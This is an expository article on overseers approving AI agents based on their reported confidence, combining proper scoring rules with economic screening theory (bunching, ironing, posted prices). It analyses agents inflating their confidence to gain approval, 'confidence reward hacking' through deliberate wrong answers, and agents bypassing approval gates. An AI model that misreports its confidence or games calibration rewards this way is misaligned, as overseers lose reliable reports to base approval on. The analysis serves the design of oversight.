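# Step thresholds and smooth rules for approving AI agents on their reported confidence

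## An agent paid for accuracy and for approval

In confidence-gated approval, an AI agent states how likely its proposed action is to succeed, and an overseer uses that number to decide whether the agent may act without human review. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reports 92% confidence that a refactoring (a rewrite meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged) is correct. The change goes in without review if the threshold is 90%, but a person reads it first if the threshold is 95%. The overseer could instead make the chance of immediate approval rise with the reported confidence, so that a report of 92% is approved more often than one of 85% and less often than one of 99%.

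An overseer choosing between the designs faces a problem of private information. An earlier version of *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) concluded that a sharp threshold sorts agents better than smooth rules can. A later version concluded instead that a continuous rule does as well as the threshold if it rises steeply enough.

Some products already work roughly like this. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the coding agent Devin waits for the user when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes an agent that sorts bug reports and rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. By default, high-confidence changes take effect at once and the rest wait for a person. The theory assumes that the agent cannot bypass approval, but GitHub warns that an agent with the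 right permissions can make the change directly, and calls the feature "a workflow convenience, not a security control". Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of proposed code changes in the company's two main codebases pass with no human reviewer.

### The players and what they stand to gain

The model has an overseer and an agent. The agent has an action it would like to take and a private probability p that the action will succeed, which economists call the agent's type. The overseer first commits to an approval rule q, which assigns a probability of approval to every possible report. The agent then learns its type and states a report r, which may differ from p. The overseer approves the action with probability q(r). Once the outcome is known, the agent receives a score for the accuracy of its report.

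In Lovén and colleagues' version, the agent receives a score on every task, including those the overseer refused. This is realistic enough for code, since a refused change can still be run through the tests. Such scoring is harder to arrange where a refused action never happens.

Three payoffs describe the overseer: u_s if the agent acts and succeeds, u_f if it acts and fails, and u_d if the overseer refuses and deals with the matter some other way, for instance by handing it to a person. Success is the best of the three and failure the worst. Approving an agent of type p yields p·u_s + (1 − p)·u_f on average. Setting that equal to u_d gives the break-even probability, at which the overseer does not care either way:

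break-even probability = (u_d − u_f) / (u_s − u_f)

Suppose that approving a good change is worth 0.6 more than sending it to review, and approving a bad one is worth 0.4 less. The break-even probability that the change is good is then 0.4. If approving a bad change were worth 5.4 less instead, the break-even probability would be 0.9. An overseer who could see every agent's belief that its change is good would approve exactly the agents whose belief is above the break-even probability. This is first-best screening. Economists use "screening" to mean sorting people, or here agents, by something only they know.

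### Scores that reward the truth

The overseer cannot see the agent's beliefs, so it has to give the agent an incentive to report them honestly. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating what she believes, and strictly proper if any other statement gives her a lower expected score.

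An obvious-looking rule, which pays the agent r if the action succeeds and 1 − r if it fails, does not pass this test. An agent of type 0.6 expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it reports 0.6, but 0.6 if it reports 1. Every type above one half would report 1 and every type below would report 0, so the overseer would learn only which side of one half each agent is on.

The standard repair dates from 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and with finding the quadratic one. They also warn that the literature has two sign conventions, some authors treating the score as a penalty and others as a reward. As a reward, the Brier score pays −(1 − r)² after a success and −r² after a failure. An agent of type p that reports r therefore expects

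−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which reaches its maximum of zero when r = p. The second term is the expected loss from the agent's uncertainty, which remains even if the agent reports honestly. An agent of type 0.5 expects −0.25 if it reports 0.5 and −0.29 if it reports 0.7, so it has no reason to report 0.7 as long as nothing else depends on the report.

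The 0.04 it would lose is its misreporting cost, and every strictly proper score has one. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest agent of type p. Gneiting and Raftery show that strict propriety amounts to G being strictly convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no straight stretches. An agent that reports r puts itself on the straight line that touches the curve at r. Its cost is the height by which that line runs below the curve at its true type:

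D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

This is a Bregman divergence, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it in the same way, as the expected reward lost by reporting something other than what one believes. For the Brier score, we can use G(p) = p², because adding a straight line to G doesn't change the result of the formula. The expected loss is then (r − p)², which depends only on how far the report is from the belief.

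Most scores are less even-handed. The logarithmic score pays ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure. Its G is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its misreporting cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory:

D(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

A type-0.4 agent that says 0.7 loses about 0.19. A type-0.7 agent that says 1 stretches the truth by the same 0.3 and loses without limit, since a failure after a claim of certainty scores minus infinity. Under the Brier score both lies cost 0.09. (It makes no sense to compare the 0.19 with the 0.09, because doubling a proper score leaves it proper. What differs is how the cost varies with the starting point.)

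### What it means to pay a language model

For a language model, payment means reward during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to give both an answer and a confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus the Brier score of the confidence. On a set of multi-step questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when only correctness was rewarded. Accuracy was nearly the same under both rewards.

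Without a reward for correctness, the Brier score favors deliberate errors. An agent that picks a hopeless answer and reports 0 confidence earns a perfect score of 0, while an honest agent with a 60% answer expects −0.24. Adding 1 for a correct answer changes the honest agent's expected reward to p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the agent does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Adding 1 does not fix the logarithmic score. An honest agent with an even chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 it gets for a deliberate error. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this use of deliberate errors confidence reward hacking, and find that a Brier penalty is safe only while its weight does not exceed the reward for a correct answer.

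Lovén and Tarkoma set the problem aside by holding the action fixed. The agent's type is the success probability of the action it prefers anyway, and it chooses only its report. This restriction matters because an agent that could also choose an easier task would have a second way to get approved.

### The price of approval

The agent in the model also wants to be let through. Its objective adds the two motives together:

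V(r; p) = −β·D(p, r) + γ·q(r)

β is the weight on accuracy and γ is the value of approval. Only their ratio, γ/β, affects what the agent reports. This ratio is the largest expected loss of score that the agent will accept to get certain approval instead of certain refusal. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that in a deployed system it would be the weight that a learned reward model puts on permission to act relative to accuracy. Their overseer controls only q. It cannot change the score, which the training pipeline has already fixed, so it cannot deduct points in exchange for approval.

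Lovén and Tarkoma use one example throughout their paper, in which the agent is scored by the Brier score, the break-even probability is 0.4 and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. Since 0.3² = 0.09, the agent will exaggerate by at most 0.3 to get certain approval. A type-0.5 agent that faces a threshold of 0.6 will report 0.6. The reserve report is the highest report that the break-even type will make to get certain approval, which is 0.7 here.

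Suppose agents' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the stake, u_s − u_f, is 1. The overseer then gains p − 0.4 by approving an agent of type p rather than refusing it. The table gives the average gain per agent.

| Policy | Gain over always refusing |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 0.10 |
| First-best screening | 0.18 |

The first-best figure is the area of a triangle with base 0.6 and height 0.6. Approving everyone yields 0.08 less, the area of the smaller triangle of types below 0.4. The overseer could approve everyone without asking the agent anything, so it can gain at most 0.08 by asking. The loss from a mistake also varies widely. Approving a type-0.1 agent loses 0.3, while approving a type-0.39 agent loses only 0.01, so a rule that errs only close to the break-even probability is nearly as good as a perfect one.

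### Approval, truth and smoothness

"Calibrated" has two meanings in this literature. In the theorems of Lovén and colleagues, a report is calibrated if it equals the agent's probability of success for the specific action it proposes. The older statistical sense, which they take from Dawid's 1982 work, requires only that about 70% of the actions the agent rates at 70% succeed, and likewise for other values. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task equally often, with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and always reports 0.5. Half its tasks succeed in the long run, so it passes Dawid's test, but it never reports what it believes. An overseer with a break-even probability of 0.4 who trusted these reports would approve everything, including the tasks with a success probability of 0.2. Screening requires the stricter sense, so "calibrated" has that meaning below.

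Even an agent that reports what it believes can be badly wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) consider sending patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accepting the rest automatically, then measure how reliable the estimates are. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model since superseded, judged patches written by the same model. On average they estimated a 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the patches worked. The experiment did not reward high estimates, so the theory's approval motive need not have contributed to the overconfidence. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the agent knows its true success probability. When it does not, first-best screening sorts agents only as well as their beliefs allow.

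An approval rule raises three separate questions, which are easy to confuse: whether the overseer approves the right agents, whether the agents' reports are true, and whether the rule is smooth. A rule that approves everyone is perfectly smooth and gives no agent a reason to lie, but it also approves every agent that should be rejected. For an example of the confusion, the abstract of the first version of *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* called sharp thresholds "the calibration-preserving design", while the introduction explained that agents still inflate their reports under such a threshold, and that the threshold restores only the correct sorting of agents into approved and rejected.

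"Smooth" is also ambiguous, because the overseer uses both a scoring rule, which pays the agent, and an approval rule, which determines whether it may act, and each can be smooth or stepped. A stepped approval rule lets the agent act if its report is at or above a threshold. A stepped scoring rule also sets a threshold, say 0.4, and fines the agent 0.8 if it reported more than that and failed, and 1.2 if it reported less and succeeded. These fines are twice the overseer's losses from the same two mistakes in the running example. Such a scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a type-0.5 agent does best by reporting above 0.4 but does equally well whether it reports 0.5 or 0.9.

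Smooth scores are sums of stepped ones. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) presents Schervish's result that practically every proper score is a weighted total of such threshold penalties, and that it is strictly proper when the weight is positive almost everywhere. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works out the case of equal weights. If an agent reports r and then fails, its penalty is 2t for every threshold t below r, which adds up to r², the Brier penalty. Other weights give other scores; *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) puts more weight on low thresholds to penalize false promises of success more heavily. The choice of weights determines what the agent earns for accuracy, but not whether permission to act should be granted all at once at a single reported confidence or increase gradually.

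## How optimal menus bunch different types together

Economists have studied screening since the 1970s, and have found that the best scheme sometimes treats different people alike on purpose, which they call bunching. In the classic case, Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, consider a monopolist who can make a product in many grades, for buyers who care about quality to different degrees. The seller knows how common each taste is but not which buyer has which, so it posts a menu of grades and prices, and buyers sort themselves by what they pick. The seller can use prices to sort buyers, whereas the overseer of an AI agent controls only approval.

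A buyer's type t is their taste for quality, and x is the quality they get. Each buyer takes one unit or none and gains t·x minus the price. In the examples below, a unit of quality x costs the seller x²/2 to make. A seller who could see tastes would give type t quality t, because at that quality a little more is worth exactly what it costs to make, and would charge t², the most that buyer would pay. A competitive market would supply the same qualities at cost.

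### Why the seller degrades the cheaper grade

Mussa and Rosen start with two kinds of buyer. Suppose their tastes are 0.6 and 1, in equal numbers. A seller who could see tastes would sell quality 0.6 for 0.36 to the less keen buyer and quality 1 for 1 to the keener one. If buyers can choose either item, the keener buyer gains nothing from the better one but gains 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 from the cheaper one, so the seller has to cut the price of the better item to 0.76.

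The seller can improve on this by making the cheap grade worse. If it lowers the quality to 0.5 and the price to 0.30, it earns only 0.005 less from the less keen buyer. The keener buyer would now gain only 0.20 from the cheap item, so the seller can raise the price of the better item to 0.80 and earn 0.04 more. Profit is highest when the cheap grade's quality is 0.2, which raises the profit from each pair of buyers from 0.44 to 0.52. If the keener buyers outnumber the others by at least three to two, the seller earns the most by dropping the cheap grade.

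Mussa and Rosen describe this as an externality that runs only upward. What the seller offers buyers with a weak taste for quality limits what it can charge every buyer with a stronger one.

### From the incentive constraint to the virtual value

With a whole range of tastes, a menu assigns a quality x(t) and a price to each type. Let U(t) be the surplus that type t gets from its own item. A type-t buyer who takes the item meant for type s pays the same price as type s but values each unit of quality at t instead of s. The buyer's surplus is then U(s) + (t − s)·x(s). For buyers to choose the items meant for them, every pair of types must satisfy the incentive constraint:

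U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·x(s)

The same must hold with t and s exchanged. Adding the two inequalities makes the surpluses cancel and leaves

(t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)) ≥ 0

so quality can never fall as type rises. If a seller tried to give type 0.6 a lower quality than type 0.5, no pair of prices would make both buyers content with their own items.

The two inequalities also determine how much profit the seller has to leave to buyers. For t above s, they put U(t) − U(s) between (t − s)·x(s) and (t − s)·x(t). As s approaches t, the bounds meet, so surplus grows with type at the rate x(t):

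U(t) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds

The seller sets U(0) to zero because a buyer who expects to lose can stay away, and the seller has no reason to offer more. A buyer of type t therefore keeps a surplus equal to the area under the quality curve from 0 to t. Myerson (1981) derives the same formula for auctions in *Optimal Auction Design*, with a bidder's chance of winning in place of quality. He also proves the converse, that every incentive constraint holds if the chance of winning never falls as type rises and surplus follows the formula. The seller can therefore choose the qualities first and calculate the prices from them.

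Now suppose the seller adds one unit of quality for the buyers near type t. Let f(t) be the density of buyers there and F(t) the share of buyers below t. The seller collects t more from each of the f(t) buyers who get the extra quality, but has to charge 1 less to each of the 1 − F(t) buyers above them. Per buyer at t, the net gain is

virtual value = t − (1 − F(t)) / f(t)

Mussa and Rosen call this marginal revenue, by analogy with an ordinary monopolist who must lower the price on all units to sell one more. The seller's expected profit is the average, over all buyers, of virtual value times quality minus the cost of that quality. If the seller ignores the rule that quality may not fall, it can choose the best quality for each type separately. With the cost x²/2, that quality equals the virtual value where the virtual value is positive, and zero elsewhere. The auction problem has the same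 structure, which *Reduced Forms* (2026) traces to expected revenue being linear in the bidders' chances of winning.

### A menu that separates every buyer it serves

Suppose all tastes between 0 and 1 are equally common. Then f(t) = 1 and F(t) = t, and the virtual value is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1. This rises with t, so choosing quality separately for each taste already satisfies the rule that quality may not fall as taste rises. A buyer with taste t above 0.5 gets quality 2t − 1, pays t² − 0.25, and keeps a surplus of (t − 0.5)². The other buyers get nothing.

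| Taste | Quality if the seller saw tastes | Quality on the menu | Price | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | none | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the keenest buyer gets the efficient quality, because there is no keener buyer who might switch to that item. If every buyer got quality t, the total value would be 1/6 per buyer. The seller earns half of that, buyers keep a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost because the seller lowers the quality some buyers get and doesn't serve others. Each buyer who purchases still gets a different item, so the menu sorts these buyers completely.

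### A menu that needs ironing

The sorting breaks down when the density of buyers falls too sharply as taste increases. Suppose the density is 1.6 for tastes below 0.5 and 0.4 above, so that 80% of buyers are in the lower half. The virtual value is then 2t − 0.625 below 0.5 and 2t − 1 above. At a taste of 0.5, it drops from 0.375 to 0.

If the seller improves the quality for types near 0.5, it has to charge less to the fifth of buyers whose tastes are above 0.5. Just below 0.5, buyers are dense, so the loss per buyer served is only 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. Just above 0.5, the same loss is spread over a quarter as many buyers, so it rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 per buyer, which causes the drop.

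If the seller set quality equal to virtual value, type 0.49 would get 0.355 and type 0.51 would get 0.02, which no prices can achieve. The seller also can't exclude only the types just above 0.5, because quality would still fall as type rises. It could exclude everyone below 0.5 as well, but that is expensive here. The best solution gives the same quality, k, to all types in an interval around 0.5.

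The interval runs from a type a to a type b. At each end the common quality has to meet the virtual value, so that quality does not jump:

2a − 0.625 = k and 2b − 1 = k

To find k, consider what happens if the seller raises it slightly. The seller gains on the types between a and 0.5, whose virtual values are above k, and loses on the types between 0.5 and b, whose virtual values are below k. On a graph of virtual value against type, the gain and the loss are two triangles on either side of the horizontal line at k, each multiplied by the density of buyers. At the best k they are equal:

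1.6 × ½ × (0.5 − a) × (0.375 − k) = 0.4 × ½ × (b − 0.5) × k

The end conditions give 0.5 − a = (0.375 − k)/2 and b − 0.5 = k/2. Substituting these and taking square roots gives 2 × (0.375 − k) = k, so k = 0.25. The interval runs from a = 0.4375 to b = 0.625, and each weighted triangle has an area of 0.00625. If the common quality k were 0.2, the gain side would be about three times the loss side, so the seller would want to raise k. If k were 0.3, the loss side would be four times the gain side.

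| Taste | Share of buyers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3125 | 50% | none |
| 0.3125 to 0.4375 | 20% | 2t − 0.625 |
| 0.4375 to 0.625 | 15% | 0.25 |
| Above 0.625 | 15% | 2t − 1 |

The seller earns 0.0396 per buyer from this menu, compared with 0.0333 if the seller did not serve the lower half. If quality could fall as type rises, the seller would earn 0.0404, so the need to bunch costs only about 2% of profit.

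The bunch also affects the price schedule. The price of additional quality rises to 0.4375 per unit as quality approaches 0.25, then jumps to 0.625 per unit just above it. Every buyer whose taste lies between those two numbers therefore chooses quality 0.25. Mussa and Rosen call this jump a corner in the price schedule.

Mussa and Rosen assume a density without jumps, but Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, note that their own solution for a seller of different quantities also covers a density that jumps, as this one does. They add that an upward jump in the density makes the virtual value, and therefore the best quantity, jump up. This leaves a gap in the menu instead of a bunch. Bunching can also occur without a jump, because the virtual value falls wherever the density declines steeply enough. Maskin and Riley point out that this must happen if tastes have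 a small enough variance within a fixed range.

### Myerson's general recipe

Myerson's problem is to sell one object to one of several bidders. He assumes that their values are independent of each other and that everyone is risk-neutral, and allows any positive, continuous density for each bidder. He calls the problem regular if each bidder's virtual value rises strictly with the bidder's type. In a regular problem, the seller does best to give the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it exceeds what the object is worth to the seller. (With a single bidder, this amounts to one take-it-or-leave-it price.)

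If the virtual value falls anywhere as bidders' values rise, the recipe would give some bidders a lower chance of winning than bidders with lower values, which breaks the incentive constraint. Myerson fixes this with a construction now called ironing. It orders the types from lowest to highest, spaced according to how common they are, and plots a running total of their virtual values. The slope of this curve at each point is the virtual value, so the curve has a hump wherever the virtual value falls. A string pulled tight beneath the curve from one end to the other follows the curve where it can and runs straight under each hump. The string's slope is the ironed virtual value, which never falls.

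For the density in the worked case, the running total is −0.13125 after the lowest 70% of buyers, −0.1 after 80% and −0.09375 after 85%. The string runs straight from the 70% point to the 85% point. It rises 0.0375 over 15% of the buyers, so its slope is 0.25, the same quality as in the equal-area calculation. At 80% the string is at −0.10625, just below the hump in the running total.

The auction gives the object to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value and breaks ties by lot. Suppose two bidders have values drawn from that same distribution. If one values the object at 0.45 and the other at 0.6, both have an ironed virtual value of 0.25, so each wins half the time. The seller accepts that the bidder who values the object less may win, because the alternative rules would earn less from bidders overall.

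This result depends heavily on the bidders' values being independent. Myerson also gives an example in which two bidders each value the object at 10 or 100, and each bidder's value makes the same value more likely for the other. The seller attaches a side-bet to any claim of a low value: the bidder pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. The bet is worth zero on average to a bidder who really has the low value, but −15 to a high-value bidder who pretends to. This deters the lie without leaving any profit to honest bidders, so the seller collects the entire value of the object, 70 on average. Private information alone therefore does not guarantee higher types a profit; the seller must also have nothing correlated with the bidder's type to bet on.

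### What the result needs, and how far it reaches

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, show that the same solution applies well beyond selling. They consider a principal who chooses an action and a payment for an agent with one hidden trait. The action may be the quality of a product, the output of a regulated monopoly or the number of workers in a firm. They leave out lotteries and make three main assumptions:

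- The agent always prefers a larger payment, and its preferences are smooth.
- The rate at which the agent trades the action against payment always moves in the same direction as the trait increases. In Mussa and Rosen's model, for instance, a keener buyer will always pay more for an extra unit of quality.
- The principal's benefit is strictly concave in the action, and the action the principal would choose for each type separately goes up and down only a finite number of times.

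Under a further technical condition that keeps the payments finite, they prove that payments can support a schedule of actions if and only if the schedule never moves in the wrong direction. The optimal schedule gives each type the action the principal would choose for that type alone, except on a finite number of intervals where the action is constant. Within each interval, the marginal benefit of changing the action averages to zero. For a seller, this benefit already accounts for the surplus left to higher types, so the choices for each type alone are based on the virtual value.

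The procedure for finding the intervals extends the equal-area calculation. Wherever the separate choices fall, it replaces the dip with a horizontal line at the height where the gains and losses along the line cancel. Because the benefit is concave, there is only one such height. If two dips are so close together that flattening each separately would leave a schedule that still falls somewhere, one longer flat stretch has to cover both. A stretch that begins at the lowest type or ends at the highest has to meet the separate choices only at its inner end. Mussa and Rosen show that their seller never bunches types at the top, because the virtual value is highest there.

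The constraint can also force every type into a single bunch. In Guesnerie and Laffont's example, workers run a publicly owned firm to maximize income per worker. A planner wants to send more workers to a more productive firm. But the workers of a productive firm have more to lose from sharing their income with a newcomer, so they would need a larger subsidy to accept one. Under fairly natural conditions, payments can support only schedules that give more productive firms no more workers than less productive ones. The best the planner can do is assign the same number of workers whatever the firm reports.

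### Bunching, exclusion and participation

Ironing is a way of calculating the bunching in an optimal menu. The two usually go together among buyers who get something, but a falling virtual value does not always call for ironing. Suppose the density is 1.6 for tastes below 0.25 and 0.8 above. The virtual value then drops at 0.25, from −0.125 to −0.5. Both values are negative, so the seller would exclude buyers on both sides of the drop anyway, and it can give each taste above 0.5 a separate quality. Myerson's regularity condition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for the menu to sort the served buyers completely.

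*Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Choné, 1998) defines bunching as giving buyers of different types identical treatment. By that definition, the excluded buyers in the uniform example also form a bunch, since all of them get nothing. But they are excluded because their virtual value is negative, not because it falls. Rochet and Choné therefore use a separate name, "bunching of the second type", for buyers outside the excluded group who get the same product.

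A participation constraint requires that each buyer gain at least as much from taking part as from staying away. It binds when the two gains are equal, which can happen even if the seller excludes no one. If tastes are uniform between 2 and 3, the virtual value 2t − 3 is positive for everyone, so the seller serves all the buyers, with qualities from 1 to 3. Only the buyer with taste 2 gets no surplus. Buyers can also be bunched without the constraint binding. In the ironed example, every buyer in the bunch pays 0.094 for the same quality and gains something from it. The buyer with taste 0.4375 gains 0.016, and the buyer with taste 0.625 gains 0.0625.

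Buyers who get the same item can still report different tastes. Instead of posting a menu, the seller could ask buyers for their tastes and assign the items itself. By Myerson's version of the revelation principle, this could produce the same result with every buyer telling the truth. Types 0.45 and 0.6 would then report their true tastes, and both would get quality 0.25. With a posted menu, the seller would learn only that each type was between 0.4375 and 0.625.

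### Several hidden traits

When buyers have one hidden trait, bunching among those served is fairly unusual, and common assumptions about the trait's distribution rule it out. An agent has one hidden trait if only its success probability is unknown, and two if its price of approval is also private.

Rochet and Stole, in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, explain why the problem is much easier with a single trait. If ten types fall in a single order, the seller faces only nine constraints, each to keep one type from taking the item meant for the type just below, provided the resulting qualities rise with type. With several traits there is no such order, and any of the ninety possible imitations may matter.

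Rochet and Choné extend Mussa and Rosen's model to products with several qualities and buyers with a separate taste for each one. There are as many qualities as tastes, so the seller could in principle give every buyer a different product, as an efficient market would. But they find that a profit-maximizing seller typically bunches some of the buyers it serves, even when the distribution of tastes is regular.

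Their example with two tastes, distributed uniformly on a square, shows why. The seller would like to take all the surplus from buyers along the two lower edges of the square, who have a weak taste for at least one quality, while serving as many of the others as possible. Suppose one buyer on those edges cares mainly about the first quality and another cares mainly about the second. A third buyer has tastes halfway between theirs. The value of a product is a weighted sum of its qualities, so the third buyer's gain from any product is the average of the other two buyers' gains. The seller therefore cannot give the third buyer a gain without also leaving one for at least one of the first two. The best compromise between the participation and incentive constraints gives some buyers with different mixtures of tastes the same product.

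In some solved examples, the seller bunches only the excluded buyers, but Rochet and Choné show that this result is fragile. In one example, tastes are uniform on a quarter disk whose straight edges lie along the axes. If the quarter disk moves even slightly away from the axes, the seller bunches other buyers too. To find the bunches, Rochet and Choné replace ironing with sweeping, a more general procedure that gives the same answer when there is only one trait.

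Their solution for the square divides it with two parallel diagonal lines. Buyers in the lowest corner get nothing, those between the lines get a product that depends only on the sum of their two tastes, and those above the upper line each get a different product. McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"*, prove that this solution is wrong. Let each taste run from a to a + 1. On the upper line, both qualities equal a, and the line meets the left edge of the square where the second taste is a + 0.816. On the top edge, where the second taste is a + 1, the second quality has to be a + 1. Near the left edge, the second quality would therefore have to rise by about 1 while the second taste rises by only 0.184. But in the region of individual products, quality can rise at most three times as fast as taste, so it could rise by at most about 0.55.

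McCann and Zhang restore consistency by adding a market segment that Rochet and Choné overlooked. It lies on either side of the diagonal, between the band and the region of individual products. The seller still bunches buyers there, but the product they get depends on which of their tastes is stronger. McCann and Zhang prove that at most one solution of the new form can meet all the conditions, but part of their argument that this is the optimum remains informal. They accept Rochet and Choné's general characterization of the optimum, and in the corrected example buyers of different types still share a product.

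## When one cut-off is the optimal screening rule

A seller can offer one item at one price instead of a finely graded menu. Buyers who value the item above the price get it and the rest get nothing, so the outcome jumps at a single valuation, as it does at an approval threshold. This is optimal for a seller with one indivisible object and one buyer, although Mussa and Rosen's seller would earn less this way than with a graded menu.

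### Why lotteries cannot beat a posted price

Suppose the object costs the seller nothing and a buyer of type t values it at t. Now x(t) is the probability that type t gets the object, rather than the quality. It can still take any value between 0 and 1, because the seller can sell lottery tickets for the object.

If buyers' values for an object are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller could let each buyer pay 0.20 for a 50% chance of getting it or 0.60 to get it for certain. Buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.8 choose the lottery, and those above 0.8 choose the guaranteed object. The seller earns 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20 per buyer.

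A seller who tossed a coin and posted a price of either 0.4 or 0.8 would treat buyers the same way on average. Type 0.6 would get the object half the time and type 0.9 would always get it. Average revenue would also be 0.20, because the price of 0.4 earns 0.24 and the price of 0.8 earns 0.16. But then the seller should drop the coin and always post 0.4. (The best price of all is 0.5, which earns 0.25.)

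Every menu of lotteries is equivalent to a randomly chosen posted price. The incentive constraint requires that x(t) never fall as t rises, so the seller can draw a number z at random between 0 and 1 and set the price at the lowest t for which x(t) reaches z, or at a prohibitive level if x never does. A type-t buyer then gets the object with probability x(t). Expected revenue is the average of virtual value times x(t), which is linear in x, so the menu earns the average of what the posted prices earn, and at least one of those prices earns at least as much as the menu.

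Later work gives a geometric version of the argument. The schedules that never fall form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. An extreme point is a schedule that is not the average of two others in the set. A schedule x with values strictly between 0 and 1 over some range of types is not extreme, because it is the average of x² and 2x − x², which also never fall and stay between 0 and 1. The only extreme points are the schedules that jump from 0 to 1 at one type and the two that are constant at 0 or at 1. *Extreme Points and Majorization* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack, 2026) is a survey built on Bauer's maximum principle, by which a linear objective on a suitable convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point.

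Manelli and Vincent, in *Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, use the same approach for a seller with any number of objects. An optimum still lies at an extreme point, but with several objects this narrows the candidates very little. According to *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2024), every feasible mechanism is then arbitrarily close to one that is uniquely best for some belief about the buyers.

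### Haggling, and virtual values that fall

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, prove that a seller gains nothing overall by haggling instead of posting a fixed price, provided that buyers are risk-neutral and arrive one at a time, and the seller can commit to a strategy. Haggling in effect means selling lottery tickets, since a buyer who refuses the first price has some chance of a lower one. It lets the seller charge keen buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse high prices.

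Their proof allows the virtual value to rise and fall any number of times. In the ironing example, 80% of buyers have values below 0.5. If the object costs the seller 0.2, the virtual value is above the cost for types between 0.4125 and 0.5, below it for types between 0.5 and 0.6, and above it again for higher types. The seller would like to skip the middle group, but the incentive constraint prevents this.

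Suppose the seller serves the lower two groups with probability h. It gains 0.01225h on the first group and loses 0.004h on the second. The total is positive and proportional to h, so h should be 1, and the best price is 0.4125. If the object cost 0.3, the total would be negative, so h should be 0, and the best price would be 0.65. The best h is always 0 or 1 here, whereas the seller's best choice with these same buyers was an intermediate quality when quality was costly.

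### How a constraint can add a second step

A limit on total sales can make the lottery useful again. Suppose the same seller has one object for every five buyers, and objects cost the seller nothing. A price of 0.5 sells to exactly a fifth of the buyers and earns 0.100 per buyer. The seller can instead let buyers choose between the object for certain at 0.5625 and a one-in-three chance of it for about 0.146.

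| Value | Share of buyers | Chance of getting the object |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4375 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.4375 to 0.625 | 15% | 1/3 |
| Above 0.625 | 15% | 1 |

This menu also uses up the supply, and it earns 0.106. On average, it is the same as posting a price of 0.4375 a third of the time and 0.625 otherwise. Posting 0.4375 alone would earn more, but 30% of buyers want the object at that price, which exceeds the supply, so this time the seller cannot drop the randomization. The middle group contains the same types that shared one quality in the ironed menu.

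Kleiner and colleagues report a general result by Nikzad from 2022 that each extra linear constraint allows an extreme point up to one more jump. The extra jump does not always occur. For example, if values are uniform, a single price remains optimal under any limit on sales.

Riley and Zeckhauser state in a footnote that a single price also remains optimal if buyers' average gain has to reach a given level, but this is not true of every distribution. Let the object cost 0.3 in the same market, and require an average gain of 0.04. The best single price is then about 0.553, which earns 0.0452. A seller who posts 0.4625 with probability 0.454 and 0.65 otherwise also meets the requirement and earns 0.0459. (They assume a density without jumps, but smoothing this one slightly would not reverse the comparison.)

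Competition between buyers can also add steps. In an example of Riley and Zeckhauser's, two buyers each value the object at 1/2, 3/4 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The best pair of take-it-or-leave-it prices is 3/4 for the first buyer and 1/2 for the second, which earns an expected 44/64. The seller can raise this to 47/64 by asking the first buyer for 7/8, then the second for 3/4, and then offering the object to the first again at 1/2. A first buyer with a value of 1 is willing to pay 7/8, because refusing leaves only a one-in-four chance of buying at 1/2. Similar competition arises when an overseer has a single slot for several rival agents, but an overseer that judges each action on its own merits is like a seller with one buyer.

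### What a single quality costs the seller

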